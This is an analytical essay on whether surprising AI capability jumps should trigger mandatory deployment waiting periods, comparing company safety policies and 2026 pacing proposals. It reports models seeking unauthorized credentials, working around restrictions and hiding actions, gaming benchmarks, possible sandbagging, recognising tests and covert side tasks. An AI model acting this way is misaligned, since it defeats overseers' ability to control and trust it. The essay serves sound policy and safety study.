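# Should surprising capability jumps trigger mandatory waiting periods before deployment?

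## From test result to release, and the argument for a wait

A waiting period for an AI model is a minimum time during which its developer may not put the model to a specified use, whatever the developer concludes about it in the meantime. One proposed reason for imposing a wait is an unexpectedly high test score. The companies that build the most capable models try to predict how well each new one will do on tests of ability, and sometimes a model scores far above the prediction. Under a mandatory rule, the company could not then release the model to customers or, in some versions, use it for its own work until the waiting period ended. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a related kind of legal wait.

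*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) called the underlying worry the "unexpected capabilities problem". A language model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills can appear abruptly. The paper's examples include modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, though researchers were already disputing how real these abrupt jumps were. Users also kept finding abilities after release, for instance by telling a model to reason step by step. The paper suggested that stricter standards in the future might include avoiding large jumps between model generations. A waiting period would apply when such a jump has happened anyway.

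### From a training run to use

A developer first trains a model to predict text from an enormous collection, then trains it further to be a useful assistant. The developer saves copies of the model during training, called checkpoints. Testing starts on these copies, well before the model is finished, so a surprise can turn up while training is still going on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is the report a developer publishes on a new model) describes tests on several checkpoints, and also on a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. Anthropic bases its final judgement on both the release candidates and the trend it saw during training.

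The tests are called capability evaluations. Many are automatic and quick. Others need outside experts to probe the model for dangerous knowledge, or volunteers to attempt a difficult task with its help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safety policy of the company behind ChatGPT, pairs automated tests, each with a warning score set in advance, with "deep dives" that can include laboratory studies. All these tests depend on elicitation, which means using good prompts, tools and extra computing to bring out everything a model can do. Since elicitation techniques keep improving, OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on ability. Time pressure already affects testing. Anthropic ran its human trials on an earlier checkpoint because they took longer, and relied on automated scores to argue that the later model was comparable.

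A model is usually deployed internally first, which means that the company's staff work with it, including on research that feeds into later models. At Anthropic, this work includes writing code and generating data, some of it with little human interaction. External deployment, to selected partners or the public, comes later; for Mythos Preview, it came after six weeks. The internal stage carries risks of its own. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

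At OpenAI, staff compile the test results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. The panel can determine whether the model has reached a dangerous level of ability or ask for deeper testing. It then makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the risk anyway.

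So the people who receive a surprising result also decide how fast to act on it, and neither procedure sets a minimum wait before they act. Anthropic's policy does set a deadline for disclosure. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose certain risks well beyond those of any model it has publicly analysed. The model can stay in use during those 30 days.

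### Thresholds and forecasts

Both of these documents are frontier safety policies, which are published commitments to test models for severe dangers and add protections as those dangers appear. METR, a research organisation that introduced the concept in 2023, found twelve companies with such policies for its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them used capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, for example by giving real help to a person with basic training who wants to make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards during its development.

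Some policies go further and provide for stopping. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The law has started to overlap with these policies. In May 2026, OpenAI published a companion framework showing how its practices line up with Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026).

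These procedures depend little on what the developer expected. A threshold is a fixed level of ability, whereas surprise depends on how a result compares with a forecast. A developer can foresee a crossing a year ahead and prepare for it, or get a result far above its forecast that stays below every threshold. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release after a leap in ability, and noted that its policy had not required this. Crossing a threshold also does not in itself lead to a wait. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in its model Astra. Less than four weeks later, it released GPT-6 Astra broadly with strengthened protections, which it described in *Safety overview* (2026).

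Two provisions come closer to the idea of surprise. OpenAI's policy extends full testing to minor updates that show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". One of Anthropic's thresholds, for the automation of AI research, requires that the company see or anticipate progress at double the pace it would have expected, and that automation plausibly explain much of the doubling. OpenAI's provision leads to more testing and Anthropic's to stronger protections, but neither imposes a minimum delay.

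### Six premises

A mandatory wait therefore needs an argument of its own. It can be laid out in six premises, and they fail in different ways.

1. Developers can recognise a surprising capability jump when it happens. If they cannot, the rule has no workable trigger. It would go off on noise and miss the models it was meant for, and the nearest substitute would be a wait before every major release.
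2. Surprise shows that the developer understands the model less well than it thought. If this is false, an unexpected high score is just a high score, and capability thresholds already deal with those.
3. People decide worse when they hurry after a surprise. Without this premise, a developer that notices a gap in its knowledge will investigate at whatever speed the work needs, and a fixed minimum adds only idle days.
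4. A wait would catch enough of the problems. Otherwise the same model goes out with the same faults, only later.
5. The wait would cost less than it saves. Failure here is partly a question of design, since a shorter wait, or one that covers fewer uses, might still pass.
6. A binding rule does better than case-by-case judgement. If it does not, waiting may still be good practice, but the word "mandatory" has to go.

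The full conclusion needs all six premises. Someone who gives each an 80% chance and treats them as independent should give the whole argument about a 26% chance. The premises are surely not independent (a longer wait reveals more but also has larger downsides), so I would not rely on the exact figure, but it is a useful caution against accepting the conclusion just because every step sounds likely.

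### Why a missed forecast weakens earlier safety evidence

The second premise makes surprise relevant. A developer forecasts a model's abilities from assumptions about what the extra computing power should add, what the new training data should teach, and how much of the model's ability the tests reveal. When a result falls far outside the forecast range, at least one of these assumptions is probably wrong, and the developer may not know which. The developer used the same assumptions to choose which dangers to test for and how closely to monitor the model in use.

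Bayes' rule determines how much confidence the developer should lose. Suppose it was 90% confident that its picture was sound, and that a score this high had a 2% chance if the picture was sound and a 20% chance if it was not. Its confidence should then drop to (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.2), or about 47%. These inputs are invented, and the result depends mostly on the ratio between the 2% and the 20%. If a developer's forecasts miss all the time, a miss is nearly as likely either way, the ratio is close to one, and the developer learns very little from another miss. This is a real concern, because Anthropic conceded in an October 2024 review, kept on its policy's history page, that its techniques could not confidently predict the safety buffer the policy had called for (Anthropic, 2026).

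A surprising capability jump most weakens the argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas its policy tracks, but that reasoning fails once a model turns out not to have those limitations. A jump also weakens arguments from track record. Part of Anthropic's safety case for earlier models was that it had built them in much the same way as their predecessors, which had shown no sign of pursuing dangerous hidden goals. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave this argument less weight, though not zero, because the gap in ability between Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, was larger than between previous releases. It also gave less weight to its experiments in deliberately training misaligned models,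 because those had used much weaker models.

However, Anthropic applied the discount because the gap was large, and a large gap that everyone had predicted would have weakened the continuity argument just as much. I think the added problem with surprise is lack of preparation. A developer that expects a big step can build harder tests and tighter monitoring beforehand, while a surprised one discovers that its tests are too easy when the model passes them. Mythos Preview reached the top of many of Anthropic's most objective evaluations, so the company had to rely more on trends it called noisy and on staff impressions it called inherently subjective.

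The same model provides the best direct evidence for the premise. During early internal use, versions of it searched computer memory for credentials they were not supposed to have, worked around restrictions and, in rare cases, hid what they had done. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents. It admitted that it had not been "aware of the level of risk" when it first deployed these versions internally, and said this kind of surprise "sets a concerning precedent". Its automated audits had struggled to imitate the long sessions on networked computers in which the behaviour occurred. This is what we would expect if premise 2 is true, but it is only one case, and there is no comparison with models that performed as forecast, which may also have led to unpleasant discoveries.

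The premise also covers slightly more than its supporters need, because a score far below forecast is evidence of misunderstanding too. The elicitation may have been poor, or the model may have been sandbagging, meaning that it performed worse under test than it would in real use. A rule that reacts only to upward surprises therefore has to rest partly on the higher stakes of a more capable model.

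### Unexpectedly able, but well behaved

The main objection is that ability and conduct are different. A chemistry student who scores far above her predicted grade is no more likely to poison someone. Developers can also measure the new model's conduct directly, without a forecast. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's best-aligned model up to that point on essentially every dimension the company could measure, meaning that its behaviour best matched the company's intentions. Behaviours related to deception fell by more than half compared with Opus 4.6. The company rated the overall risk from misaligned behaviour "very low".

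But Anthropic also judged that this best-aligned model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. It compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but is hired for harder climbs in more remote places, which can add more danger than the extra care removes. To use invented numbers again, if a model takes reckless actions half as often per task and people give it four times as many unsupervised tasks, the number of reckless actions doubles, and each may do more damage.

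Direct measurements of conduct also depend on ability, because a more capable model may be better at recognising a test. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview could probably recognise some of its evaluations as tests. In one test of whether a model can carry out a secret side task unnoticed, the success rate on transcripts with long written reasoning rose from roughly zero to 3.8%. That rate is still low, but if this skill kept growing, good behaviour under test would be less reassuring.

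I think the objection succeeds against a strong reading of premise 2, on which surprise is evidence that a model will behave badly. It does not defeat a weaker reading, which is enough for the argument: evidence that assumed a less capable model counts for less until someone repeats the work on the actual model. Behavioural tests on the final checkpoint keep much of their value, but arguments from inability may keep almost none. The developer can replace the lost evidence by gathering more, which is a problem for any wait that bars internal use, because internal use can provide that evidence. The most concerning behaviour in early versions of Mythos Preview was discovered when Anthropic's staff used the model for complex work, and its evaluation suite had not revealed how serious the problem was.

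## What counts as a surprising capability jump

A surprising capability jump is an evaluation result well above the range that the developer forecast for that model and recorded before running the tests. People who see a high score can usually find reasons why they should have expected it, so a forecast reconstructed afterwards is unreliable. The first premise, that a developer can recognise a surprising jump when it happens, therefore depends mostly on this record. The record must specify the checkpoint, the tests and their scoring, the tools and computing power that testers may use, and a central estimate and spread for the result. Surprise is the distance between the result and the central estimate, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread).

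Suppose the developer forecasts a score of 150 on some index of ability, with a standard deviation of 3, and the model scores 159. That score is (159 − 150) / 3 = 3 standard deviations above the forecast. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution, a model would beat a sound forecast by at least this much only about once in 740 times. That probably understates the chance, because no developer has hundreds of past models to estimate the standard deviation from. If the developer estimated it from how eight earlier models scattered around a straight line, it should use a distribution with fatter tails (Student's t with six degrees of freedom), which raises the chance to about 1.2%, or one in 83.

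A forecast for one model also differs from a trend over time, because the developer knows things about the model that the trend leaves out, such as its size. When Claude Mythos Preview scored above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that this should surprise nobody, since the model was larger than its predecessors. But he thought the timing and suddenness of its hacking ability had surprised people, including those at Anthropic who built it. These views are compatible if a forecast that accounted for the model's size would have been about right on general ability but too low on hacking.

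### Results that are easy to mistake for a surprise

A model can set a record score without being a surprising jump. Claude Mythos 5, which followed Mythos Preview in June 2026, had the highest index value of any model Anthropic had released or assessed, but its improvement over Mythos Preview matched the pace of earlier progress. Anthropic also judged it to be near the company's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. A model can therefore improve at the expected pace and still need much stronger protections.

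The reverse happened with Claude Opus 5, which belongs to a line of smaller models. Opus 5 set no clear record, because Anthropic could not statistically distinguish its index value from that of Mythos 5 (162.1 against 161.3). But it was the first Opus model above the old trend, after two predecessors had stayed on it. Someone who forecast Opus 5 from earlier Opus models would have had more reason to be surprised than someone who forecast Mythos 5 from Mythos Preview.

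Better elicitation can also produce a jump. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions, and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, achieved a 399-fold speedup with the standard scaffold. A developer that changed the model and the scaffold together would not know which change had pushed the result above its forecast.

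Sometimes the score is wrong. In another test, the model has to make a small language model train faster. In June 2026, Anthropic discovered that earlier runs had used several types of processor. When it repeated the test on one type, Mythos Preview's speedup rose from about 42-fold to 61-fold. Claude Sonnet 4.6's speedup rose by 59% and Opus 4.6's by only 2%. Models can also cheat. Mythos Preview moved its computation outside the timed part of one test, and in another it found the grader's test data and trained on them. Anthropic excluded invalid trials and had people check the top-scoring ones.

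Even a correct index can change after a forecast is made. Anthropic recalculates its index whenever it adds models and benchmarks, and the value for Mythos 5 went from 161.3 in June to 159.5 in Anthropic's September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. The change was well within the error bars, but 1.8 points is more than half a standard deviation in the example above. The forecast and the result therefore have to use the same version of the index.

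### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about sudden capability jumps for years before anyone proposed waiting periods for them. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't. On the tasks they collected, scores stayed near chance across a wide range of model sizes and then climbed quickly, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the climb.

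Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that apparent jumps in capability often result from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and earns credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each symbol right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it gets about 11% of answers right. At 90% per symbol it gets 35%, and at 99% it gets 90%. Steady improvement on individual symbols therefore looks like a sudden jump in correct answers. When the researchers rescored arithmetic problems to give partial credit, scores rose smoothly. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

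The same argument came up over Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who imagined an AI that starts at an IQ of 100 and gains one point a year. On a benchmark of tasks that all require an IQ of 120, it would go from 0% to 100% in year 20. Mowshowitz accepts this but replies that the tasks above the threshold are sometimes the ones that matter. This seems right for hacking, because an attacker who completes only nine-tenths of an attack does not gain access.

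Later work partly supported both sides. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that models stayed at chance on some tasks until their general error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even with smooth scoring. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) showed that some of these jumps can be predicted by training small models further on the task itself. The extra training made the jump appear earlier, and in some cases the researchers could then predict it for models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

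Whether a capability rises sharply or smoothly matters less for a waiting rule than the dispute suggests, because a developer can correctly forecast a sharp rise or badly underestimate a smooth one. Developers should forecast a finely graded score alongside the pass rate, because the graded score changes earlier.

### How Anthropic measured the jump in Mythos Preview

With Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a formal test for a break in its own capability trend. The company first combined hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into one index, using a method adapted from the research group Epoch AI. The method relies on item response theory, a statistical technique common in educational testing. It assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty on a single scale, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. A model can be placed on the scale without results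 from every benchmark, although fewer results mean wider error bars. The calculation covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data.

Anthropic then plotted its own models' index values against time, keeping only models that had set a new high. It picked a breakpoint, fitted one straight line to the models before it and another to the models after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means progress became twice as fast. Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one for each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

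A single jump could account for nearly all of that range. If a trend rises 12 points a year and a new model lands 6 points above it, a line drawn to that model from a breakpoint six months earlier rises 12 points in half a year, 6 from the trend and 6 from the jump. That is 24 points a year, twice the old slope. If the breakpoint is only two months earlier, the line rises 8 points in a sixth of a year, which is 48 points a year, or four times the old slope. The real numbers were similar. Earlier models gained about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview landed about 5.8 points above their trend line. That distance, worth about five months of progress, is therefore a better measure of surprise than the ratio of the slopes.

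Anthropic called the error bars on Mythos Preview's score quite large and blamed a shortage of hard benchmarks. Most benchmarks in the index were below the model's level. On a standard item response theory curve, a model four units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 98%, and a model six units above it scores 99.8%. A few errors in the answer key could hide that gap of less than two points, even though the difference in ability is large. This is a problem for any trigger based on test scores, because the measurement is least precise for the models that jump furthest.

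Anthropic also ran a "walk-forward" check. It recalculated the index as of each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to find out whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. This comes closest to a true test of forecasting, but Anthropic did not give the result. It did report that the size of the bend varied significantly when it changed the data and methods. The measurement was also new, so the bend was a departure from a trend line that Anthropic drew afterwards, which is weaker evidence of surprise than a departure from a forecast recorded in advance.

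The bend raised an awkward possibility for Anthropic, that AI was already speeding up AI research enough to cross one of its thresholds. The company gave four reasons for concluding otherwise:

- It interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, who had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, and also the hardest to substantiate in public.
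- The measurement looks backward. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the bend cannot reveal what Mythos Preview itself will add.
- Technical staff estimated in a survey that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. But new ideas also need computing power for testing, and Anthropic put the effect on overall progress at less than a doubling.
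- Early claims that the model had made major research contributions shrank on follow-up, as striking first estimates often do.

These reasons vary in strength. The measurement looks backward, which limits what it can show but is not evidence against acceleration. The survey-based estimate depends on how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, which is hard to know. However, METR later suspected that staff had overstated their productivity gains, which would strengthen Anthropic's case.

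The best evidence against compounding AI-driven gains came from later models. If gains had been compounding, Mythos 5 should have been further from the old trend line than Mythos Preview, but it was about the same distance away. After Opus 5, Anthropic still called the picture "not conclusive". By September, it read the evidence as showing a one-time event that had raised the whole trend line without making later progress faster. The cause does not determine whether the jump was surprising, because an unforeseen discovery by human researchers upsets a forecast just as much as unforeseen help from AI.

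Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives a narrower estimate, combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a similar index. Most of them measure exploit development, the ability to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

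The interval describes how precisely Epoch AI could measure the lead. A developer would also need to know how far models usually are from the line before calling seven months a surprise. The result depended on the version tested. An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview scored very close to GPT-5.5, and some people who saw no leap had been looking at that checkpoint's scores.

### How often the alarm would be false

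The more scores a developer tracks, the more often one of them will be extreme by chance. A developer that tests 6 new models a year on 12 indicators, such as biology, hacking and research skill, makes 72 comparisons with a forecast. If it counts a score as surprising when it falls in the top 2.5% of results expected under a sound forecast (1.96 standard deviations above the mean), it should expect 72 × 0.025 = 1.8 false alarms a year. At three standard deviations, the expected number falls to about 0.1.

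The table also shows the downside of a stricter limit. It assumes normally distributed errors, a stated standard deviation of 3 as in the earlier example, and indicators that vary independently. A "real jump" here is an unforeseen advance that raises the expected score by 9 points.

| Alarm limit | False alarms a year | Chance of at least one a year | Real jumps caught | False alarms a year if the true standard deviation is 4.5 |
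|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 standard deviations | 1.8 | 84% | 85% | 6.9 |
| 2.5 standard deviations | 0.4 | 36% | 69% | 3.4 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.1 | 9% | 50% | 1.6 |

The strict limit nearly eliminates false alarms, but it misses half of the real jumps of this size on any one indicator. Overconfidence is more worrying, as the last column shows. If the developer states a spread two-thirds as wide as it should be, even the strict limit gives 1.6 false alarms a year, almost as many as the loose limit gives with a correct spread. This error is easy to make because developers have few past models to calibrate on. A developer that wanted to avoid alarms would have an incentive to forecast high or state a very wide spread, which matters for whether the wait should be compulsory.

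Real indicators are correlated, since a model that is better at coding than expected is often better at hacking too. This leaves the expected number of alarms unchanged but concentrates them in fewer models. At the 2.5% limit, independent indicators would set off at least one alarm for about 1.6 of the 6 models each year. If all 12 were perfectly correlated, only 0.15 models a year would set off alarms, with 12 alarms each time. The true figure lies in between, and a developer could estimate it from past releases. Repeating a surprising test under the original settings before declaring a jump would remove many scoring errors and lucky runs, but it would not correct a spread that was too narrow.

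### Hard cases

A jump in a single domain can be hard to detect in an average. Suppose a model beats its forecast by 9 points on one of the 12 indicators and matches it on the other 11. The average rises by 9 / 12 = 0.75 points. If the indicators' errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average has a standard deviation of 3 / √12, or about 0.87 points, so the rise looks ordinary. The definition therefore has to apply to each domain separately, and the developer cannot avoid the false-alarm problem by monitoring a single index.

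The domains may need to be narrow. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reported "continued improvement" on capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained hacking puzzles, and "significant improvement" on simulated attacks with many steps. Finding flaws is a separate skill, and Epoch AI could not tell how large the model's practical advance in it was. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after some of them had gained access to the model. But Anthropic's programme for these organisations came with up to $100 million in credits, so they may have found more flaws mainly because they searched harder. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. On this evidence,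 exploit development is a plausible case of a surprising jump, but a developer could not say the same of flaw-finding without first setting a fixed budget for each search.

METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published in September, show a similar split among AI research skills. The model did markedly better than Anthropic's earlier public models on a contest to train a small language model quickly, and METR found this consistent with an above-trend gain in specific skills. The model remained below expert level on open-ended research and on judging arguments. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained the model on tasks similar to the contest. If so, Anthropic should have expected a high score, though outsiders had reason to be surprised.

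Other jumps appear months after release, when somebody builds a better tool. The model has not changed, and its original forecast, which specified the tools, was not wrong. The most workable answer is to treat the model and the new tool as a new system with its own forecast. At release, the developer could record a range for how much it expects better tools to add over the next six months, and a larger gain would count as a surprise. The scaffold that more than doubled Opus 4.6's speedup is a reason to make this range wide. Noticing such a gain would require further tests after release, and a waiting period could then cover only new uses of the model, since customers would already have it.

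The last case is a steady but very fast trend that surprises nobody. It never counts under the definition, however dangerous the models become, so the developer has to rely on capability thresholds instead. An accelerating trend can also go uncounted. Suppose progress doubles from 12 to 24 points a year and the developer releases a model every two months. If it forecasts each model's score by adding the old gain of 2 points to the latest result, each model will gain 4 points and beat its forecast by only 2, or two-thirds of a standard deviation. This could happen six times a year without any release counting as a surprising jump.

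Comparing new models with an old forecast would help a developer catch a gradual acceleration. After a year, the newest model would be 12 points above the forecast made at the start. But a forecast for a year ahead is less certain, so its standard deviation should be larger. If it is 5 points, the 12-point gap is 2.4 standard deviations, still below the strict limit. The developer would therefore have to use a lower limit for long-range forecasts and accept more false alarms.

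## What a waiting period is and how it differs from a pause, a gate or a staged release

A trigger only determines when a waiting period applies. The rule also has to state what the developer may not do during the wait, when the wait starts, what ends it, which exceptions apply and who may change its length. These choices matter at least as much as the number of days. For example, a 60-day wait before selling a model has very different effects from a 60-day wait before using it for research.

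### The parts of a waiting period

A rule can bar any of four activities: training the model further, using it inside the company, using it for research on its successors, and releasing it to outsiders. Research on successors is one kind of internal use, so a rule that bars only this research still lets other staff use the model. This narrower rule burdens the developer less but is harder to enforce, because someone has to decide which work counts as research on successors. A rule that bars all internal use except safety testing requires fewer of these decisions.

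The choice of starting point can move the end of the wait by months. Suppose a developer saves a nearly finished checkpoint on 1 February, ends training on 1 March and releases the model to the public on 15 April. A 60-day wait ends on 2 April if it starts from the February checkpoint, on 30 April if it starts from the end of training, and on 14 June if it starts from the public release. The earliest start favors the developer, who can keep improving the model for the first four weeks of the wait.

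A waiting period can end on a set date or when the developer meets a condition, such as completing a set of tests. Only a date guarantees a minimum length, because a developer that judges for itself whether it has met a condition can end the wait on the first day. If the condition is too hard to meet, the wait may never end. A rule can also require both, for example at least 60 days and a completed set of tests.

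Most designs need an exception for testing, because people can't learn anything new about a model without running it. They also need limits on who can change the length of the wait. An outside agency can extend it without weakening the minimum, but the rule isn't binding if the developer can shorten it.

### The proposals of 2026

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow their gains in ability so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In November he proposed a mechanism in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which lists five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. This ranges from routine jobs that AI companies have given models for years, such as writing code that filters training data, to a model building its successor without any human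 involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks the latter may soon be possible and would be dangerous, and his waiting period is meant to draw a line between the two. For 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later frontier models, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version on its own, as an experiment. Häggström (2026) quotes the commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and considers it far too weak. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company may lengthen the period over time, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It is unclear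 whether "the frontier" means Anthropic's own best model or the best in the industry, and whether researchers may use earlier checkpoints while training continues. The question about checkpoints matters because Anthropic's staff worked with early versions of Claude Mythos Preview.

Research also continues during these waits. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

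Anna Wang (2026) proposed a stricter rule earlier in November in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. The rule would bar all internal use of a checkpoint, apart from safety testing, until X days after the developer files the checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the exact numbers that make up the model. Further training changes the hash, so the new version needs its own filing and wait. Under a 10-day wait, staff at a developer that filed a checkpoint every week would always be working with a version between 10 and 17 days old.

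Wang would let a legislature set the length of the waiting period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The developer could keep training the checkpoint during that time. Wang considered barring this too, but thought developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing and save up better training methods to apply all at once when training resumed. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early for a specific purpose, such as countering a model that is already causing damage.

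The longest delay comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. It suggested that companies should use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier for AI research. The group would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop these exemptions if companies could exploit them. The group later called such rules deployment lags. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes a lag, whose cutoff moves forward with time, from a freeze, which permanently bars research use of models above a chosen level of ability.

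Two other writers would tie internal research use to public release. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), proposed amending Amodei's plan so that no model could build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. He argues that a company that does not trust its safeguards enough to release a model should trust them even less when the model is building the next one. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would limit internal research to publicly released models. Brinton's rule is not strictly a waiting period, because the developer can end the restriction at any time by releasing the model.

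| Proposal | Models covered | What it bars | Clock starts | Wait ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities | Improving later frontier models | End of training | After 60 to 90 days, or later if an agency extends it |
| Anthropic's experiment | Models that advance the frontier | Research to improve later models | End of training | After 14 days |
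| Wang | Families substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait | Internal use, except safety testing | Filing of the hash | After X days, initially 10 |
| AI Futures Project | All models | AI research | End of training | After perhaps 9 months |
| Patel | All models | Building a successor | Public release | After 90 days |
| Brinton | All models | Internal research | No clock | On public release |

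The choice of baseline in the second column can determine whether a series of small gains ever triggers a wait. Suppose a "substantial" gain is 5 points on some index and a developer's successive models each gain 2 points. If the rule compares each model with the one just before it, no model ever has to wait. Wang compares new models with the last one that completed a wait, so the third model, which is 6 points above that baseline, has to wait. This would also help with gradual acceleration, where no single step looks large. The passage in Amodei's essay does not specify a baseline, but a law would have to.

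Most of these rules restrict research but not sales. With a 60-day wait and Mythos Preview's six-week timetable from internal to external deployment, customers would be using a model before Anthropic's researchers could use it to build the next one. The AI Futures Project counts this order as an advantage of its own proposal, because society can start responding to a model before the model speeds up research. But the wait would not stop a developer from immediately selling a model with a surprising jump in hacking ability.

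### Pauses, gates, safety cases and staged rollouts

A pause stops development, whereas a developer in a waiting period can continue training and research. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes a pause as halting progress and resuming it later, and contrasts it with pacing, which means choosing how fast development goes. Amodei supports pacing but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. The AI Futures Project proposes a temporary pause as one option, and suggests enforcing it by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training.

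Anthropic is also doing something closer to a pause. It has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. BNN Bloomberg reported that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. The 14-day wait, by contrast, restricts the use of a model that already exists.

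An approval gate depends on somebody's decision. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal that the government be able to block releases, internal deployments and training that pose an unacceptable risk. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, as saying that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to progress past successive capability thresholds. Approval can come in a day or be withheld for years, whereas a waiting period ends on schedule even if the tests went badly. A waiting period therefore cannot keep a dangerous model out of use unless some other rule takes over, but it works without anybody having to judge the model correctly.

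A gatekeeper can ask for a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes a version in which a company must argue convincingly that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors are unconvinced, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns. Westover thinks nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. As a stopgap, he would accept a six-month deployment lag, which doesn't depend on such an argument.

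The AI Futures Project had been more favourable to safety cases in August, at least if governments could run the system well. If a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, the company should withdraw the model until it has a fix, and slowing down is a poor substitute. After a surprising capability jump, a waiting period and a safety case could work together. The surprise weakens the existing safety case, and the wait provides time to write a new one, but does not by itself oblige anyone to do so.

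In a staged rollout, the developer immediately releases the model to a small share of users and widens access only while measurements stay within set limits. Giving a new model to 1% of customers on the first day would therefore violate a waiting period on external release. The distinction is less sharp if the company then holds the rollout at 1% for a fixed two weeks, because the other 99% in effect face a waiting period.

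### What the time is for

A waiting period can give the developer time to think, testers time to gather evidence, or others time to prepare. A design that works for one purpose can be useless for another.

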